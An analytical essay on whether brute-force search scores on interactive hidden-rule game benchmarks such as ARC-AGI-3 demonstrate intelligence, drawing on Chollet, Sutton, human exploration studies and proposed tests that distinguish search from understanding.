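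A game from DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, shows how an agent can choose its trials to rule out explanations. The player enters strings made from the letters *a* to *d* and learns whether each one satisfies the rule. Schema's agent, running GPT-6 Astra, first guessed that a string must end in *a*, but the game rejected *ba*. It then guessed that a string must start and end in *a*, but the game accepted *ac*. Its third guess was that a string must contain more *a*'s than *b*'s. It tried *baa*, *abba* and *cad* to check whether the number of letters mattered rather than their order, and all three results fit the rule. After 12 trials in total, it classified eight new strings correctly. A search that tried all 340 strings of up to four letters would still have had no rule to apply to longer ones.

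Language-model agents still waste many actions. Banwait checked 9,913 of Sarbloh's actions and found that 2,331 had led back to a situation the agent had already seen on the same attempt. A state graph could have helped it avoid these repeats. Banwait then tried a guard that stops a planned sequence as soon as it returns to an earlier situation. With the guard, the model sent more of its moves one at a time, and the number of completed levels rose only from 50 to 52 out of 97. In the recorded games, the guard would also have interrupted six moves that won a level. Returning to a familiar position is sometimes part of a good plan, for instance when the player goes back to fetch something that the frame doesn't show clearly.

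More reasoning before each action can also make a test cheaper. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. ARC Prize explains that the model solved games in fewer actions when it reasoned more, so it needed fewer calls and less text overall.

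## What a score won by search shows about general intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives the main reason not to treat a search program's score as a direct measure of intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or practice, so two systems can get the same score even though one worked out nearly everything for itself and the other almost nothing. To compare them, a reader has to know how much built-in knowledge and practice each one had.

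ARC Prize writes that brute-force search shows skill but "is not a demonstration of intelligence". Chollet's argument implies a weaker conclusion, that a score from a search that uses many resources is weak evidence of intelligence. It doesn't settle what a score from a search that uses few resources shows.

### What a filtered search uses up

A search program gets its practice by taking actions. With 4,000 actions for each of the six preview games, the graph explorer solved 19 levels, or one for about every 1,260 actions. The eight-hour runs allowed up to 92,000 more actions per game, and it solved 11 more levels by the researchers' own count, using an average of at most about 50,000 additional actions per level. The program was the same in both cases, so the 11 extra levels can't reflect greater intelligence.

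Computation matters less for this program. Rudakov and colleagues note that its computing needs grow in proportion to the number of states. Computation matters more on the ARC puzzles, where a solver can test candidates without acting. Chollet's formula has terms for prior knowledge and practice but none for computation, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* asks whether massive search at test time is intelligence or only a "brute-force approximation" of it. A score alone would not show what a result cost. The survey reports that the cost of a leading ARC-AGI-1 result fell 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 per puzzle for OpenAI's o3 to about $12 for GPT-5.2, largely because the newer system ran fewer attempts in parallel.

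Third, the search depends on human knowledge. The graph explorer learns nothing that carries over from one level to the next, and its advantage over random play comes from choices that Rudakov and colleagues made, including masking status bars and grouping clicks by object.

Some of this knowledge gives the program no unfair advantage, because human players also see objects instead of 4,096 separate cells, and ARC Prize allows that kind of basic knowledge. The status-bar mask is harder to justify, because a person new to the games has to work out that the bar is only a counter. ARC Prize can count actions and put a price on computation, but there is no unit for measuring human design choices. A researcher can still estimate how much a choice helps by removing it and measuring how many more actions the program needs.

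### The case for search

Nicky Case and Nora Danger, who built AlexNot, take the opposing view in a paper whose title includes the phrase "Problem-Solving is Search". They describe an ARC puzzle as a miniature version of science, in which the solver observes, forms a theory, applies it and repeats. Finding a good theory requires going through candidates, so search is one way to reach understanding. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny cost, which shows that a program can do some of this without a neural network.

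Case and Danger also accept that brute force with unlimited resources could solve any task without intelligence. They therefore defend only efficient search, which brings them close to Chollet's view. They disagree with ARC Prize's blanket statement about search more than with the argument behind it.

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) uses the history of AI to defend search. Researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into AI systems, which helped at first but later held them back. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computers get faster. In one of his examples, deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997. Researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game objected that people don't play that way.

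Sutton wants agents that make discoveries, not ones "which contain what we have discovered". By that standard, the graph explorer's hand-written rules for spotting buttons are a weakness, and StochasticGoose's learned filter is an improvement. StochasticGoose finished more hidden levels, 18 against a median of 16 for the corrected graph explorer, but we can't conclude much about the two approaches in general from such a small difference.

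*The Bitter Lesson* is also about computation, and a faster computer doesn't give an agent more actions in a game that limits them. The agent can benefit from extra computing power only by using it between actions, as the successful agents of 2026 did when they searched inside a game model. Sutton's argument supports that kind of search much more than it supports clicking until a level ends. His argument is also about which methods perform best, and a method can perform well without meeting Chollet's definition of intelligence.

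Another objection is that ARC Prize has built its conclusion into the test. *ARC-AGI-3* lists penalising brute force first among the advantages of counting actions, and it describes a system that blindly tries many options as less intelligent than one that quickly forms a model. If intelligence means using few actions, a brute-force program gets a low score by definition, so the score isn't independent evidence that it lacks intelligence.

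The objection is only partly right. RHAE doesn't consider how an agent chooses its actions, so a search would get a full score if it needed as few actions as a person. ARC Prize also has a reason to care about the number of actions that doesn't depend on the definition, because each action outside a game may use resources or carry a risk. But an agent can need many actions because it never understands the game or because it understands it slowly, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

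### How people explore a new game

Studies of human players show how people explore when they are trying to understand a game. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) asked 300 people to play simple video games with four to six levels each. The 90 games included many variants of the same designs. Each person played six games, and twenty people played each game. Players knew only which keyboard keys they could use and that they should try to work out how each game worked. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied between players, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance.

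People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

*κ* = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / actions taken).

Finishing all five levels of a game in 1,000 actions gives a score of 0.005. Finishing two of the five in 250,000 actions gives 0.0000032, about 1,560 times lower. DDQN, a refined version of the DQN agent from the Atari tests, had a result similar to the second case on a game about pushing boxes into holes. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

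The researchers also recorded which objects players touched in 78 of the games. People took short, direct paths to particular objects, especially kinds they had not yet touched. Once they knew what an object did, they touched it again only if it was useful or they couldn't avoid it. People touched deadly objects only a few times in a game, while DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them. DDQN spent most of its time on walls and other neutral objects, which it kept bumping into because they were the most common.

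People also need fewer tests than a search with a state graph. In the earlier example based on ls20, the player and the symbol could be in 5,304 situations, and the graph explorer might have to test each of the four arrow keys in every one, for a total of 21,216 tests. A person assumes that blocks of the same colour behave the same way everywhere, so one touch for each kind of block may be enough. StochasticGoose makes a similar assumption when it raises its estimate for every button that looks like one that worked. But it learns only that clicking the button changes the frame, while a person also notices how the frame changes.

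Tsividis and colleagues built an agent called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent) to imitate this way of learning. EMPA writes a model of the game and gives itself exploration goals, such as touching a new kind of object. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. They then replaced the exploration goals with occasional random actions but kept the game model and the planner. This version failed badly on games that require several steps, such as fetching a key to open a door, before the player discovers how to win, because random actions seldom complete such a sequence.

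But EMPA also supports the defence of search. It plans by searching through simulated futures, starting with the most promising, and discarding those too similar to ones it has already explored. This is a filtered search, and EMPA solved fewer games without the filter. The search runs inside EMPA's model of the game, so a failed trial uses no actions in the real game.

The study has two limits as evidence about brute force. First, DDQN explores at random for well over its first thousand actions, so its results show how much better people are than random play. The study didn't compare people with a filtered search or a state graph, which would have been much stronger baselines. Second, EMPA had a great deal of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it wrote its models in part of the language the designers had used to write the games. Even with only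 ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> different games, but EMPA was given the form of the rules in advance. This knowledge counts against EMPA under Chollet's definition, but it doesn't affect the findings about people.

### Exploration as experiment

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, including Chollet, 2025) argues that people explore a game through a series of experiments, choosing actions to find out which of their ideas about the game are right.

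For example, a player may wonder whether a blue block is a wall or the exit. After each observation, the odds change as follows:

new odds of exit = old odds × (probability of the observation if it is the exit) / (probability if it is a wall)

A step across empty floor looks the same in both cases, so the last two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change. Touching the block shows which case is true. StochasticGoose's filter rates the step highly because the frame changes. If the block turns out to be a wall, the filter records the touch as an action with no effect, even though a person would have learned more from it than from the step.

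Ying and colleagues propose testing AI systems on a steady supply of new games, with rules that players have to discover and that may change during play. They criticize most existing tests because they mainly measure how well an agent performs after a change rather than how it adapts. They also concede that an agent may not need a model of the game to learn fast. A very large system that only reacts to what it sees might adapt well by drawing on patterns from varied training, though they regard this as an open question.

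### What a high or low score can prove

The graph explorer finished as66 in all five of its eight-hour runs, which proves that an agent can finish the game without understanding it. But finishing the game doesn't show that an agent lacks understanding, since a person who finishes it may understand it.

The same kind of calculation as for the blue block shows how much a win reveals about an agent whose method is unknown. A win multiplies the odds that the agent understands the game by

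(probability of winning with understanding) / (probability of winning by search alone).

For as66, both probabilities are close to 1 when the budget is large, so a win is almost no evidence either way. The third level of ls20 is more informative, because the graph explorer failed there in all five runs. But those runs alone can't rule out a search that succeeds 45% of the time, since it would still have about a 5% chance of failing all five. The number of states on that level is a better reason to expect search to fail.

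Action counts help distinguish brute force from other approaches, but mostly on later levels. On the first level of vc33, the graph explorer needed only about twice as many actions as people, but on the sixth it needed more than a thousand times as many. An agent that finishes the sixth level in about as many actions as people is therefore very unlikely to be using brute force in the game itself. It might still be searching inside a model of the game, but it would have to work out the rules first.

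The code for StochasticGoose and the graph explorer is public, so readers don't have to infer the method from the score. That inference matters for commercial language models, whose workings are much harder to inspect.

Low scores are just as easy to misread. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with the Duke harness and 0.0% without a harness, so the zero didn't come from an inability to read the frames or send commands. But the harness contained strategies people had written, so the 97.1% doesn't show what the model could have worked out alone.

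A slow model can also keep a score down. Fluxonian, the language-model program in the preview contest, used only a small part of its action budget because its model was slow, and it might have finished more than five levels with a faster one. Under the scoring rule, an agent that slowly works out every rule can also get the same low score as one that wins a few easy levels by luck.

### Checks that separate search from understanding

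A tester can check whether an agent learns anything on one level that helps on the next by having two copies play the fourth level of a game, one with its memory of the first three levels and one without. If the first copy needs 50 actions and the second needs 500, learning from the earlier levels reduced the number of actions by 90%. StochasticGoose would show no reduction, because it starts afresh on every level.

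A saving does not prove understanding, since an agent may only have learned which buttons respond. The new level should therefore require the agent to use an old rule in a new arrangement. Tsividis and colleagues saw this kind of test expose shallow learning in a game about catching butterflies. DDQN won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but failed to win the fifth within a million, because the obstacles were laid out slightly differently. People and EMPA had no trouble with the fifth level.

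A tester can also change a rule without changing how the game looks. In ls20, the marker that changes the symbol's colour could change the symbol's shape instead. An agent with a game model should notice the wrong prediction at the first touch, correct one rule and apply the correction everywhere. A program that replays stored moves will keep making the same moves, and one with a state graph will have to correct its map one situation at a time. The test works only if the agent plays both versions. The 90 games in the human study included variants with altered rules, but nobody played more than one version of a game, so the results don't show how quickly people adjust to such changes.

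*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes AutumnBench, a benchmark of 43 small grid worlds that includes tests with altered rules. The agent first explores a world without any goal or reward, resetting it as often as it likes, and decides when it is ready for the test. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129. In one, the agent has to report when the world stops following its original rules. In another, it fills in hidden parts of a frame. In the third, it has to produce a particular arrangement of objects. The agent knows beforehand which kind of test to expect, but not the details.

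This design removes the signal that brute-force search relies on, because no level ends during exploration. It also scores only actions, so a person, a neural network and a program that writes code can all take the same test without explaining what they have learned.

The test that hides parts of a frame checks whether an agent can predict something it hasn't seen. StochasticGoose's network could not attempt it, because the network predicts only whether a frame will change. A state graph could give correct answers about situations it had already recorded, so the tester has to choose situations the agent never visited. Warrier and colleagues found that 517 people did much better than five leading AI models, and they attribute the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs. The models date from 2025 and are well behind today's. The experiment tested only people and AI models,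 so it doesn't show how a program like the graph explorer would do.

Finally, a tester can run the same agent with several limits on the number of actions, as Ying and colleagues recommend. The graph explorer solved two levels of lp85 with a limit of 4,000 actions per game and five with 96,000, so the larger budget accounted for much of its score there. On ls20 it solved two levels with either limit. An agent that understands a game should solve most of the levels it can within a few hundred actions.

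The same test helps to explain a low score. If the score rises sharply with a larger action budget, the agent could solve the game but needed more actions. If the score stays flat, the tester can keep the number of actions fixed and change how the agent receives the frame or stores its memories. An improvement then suggests that the interface was the obstacle.
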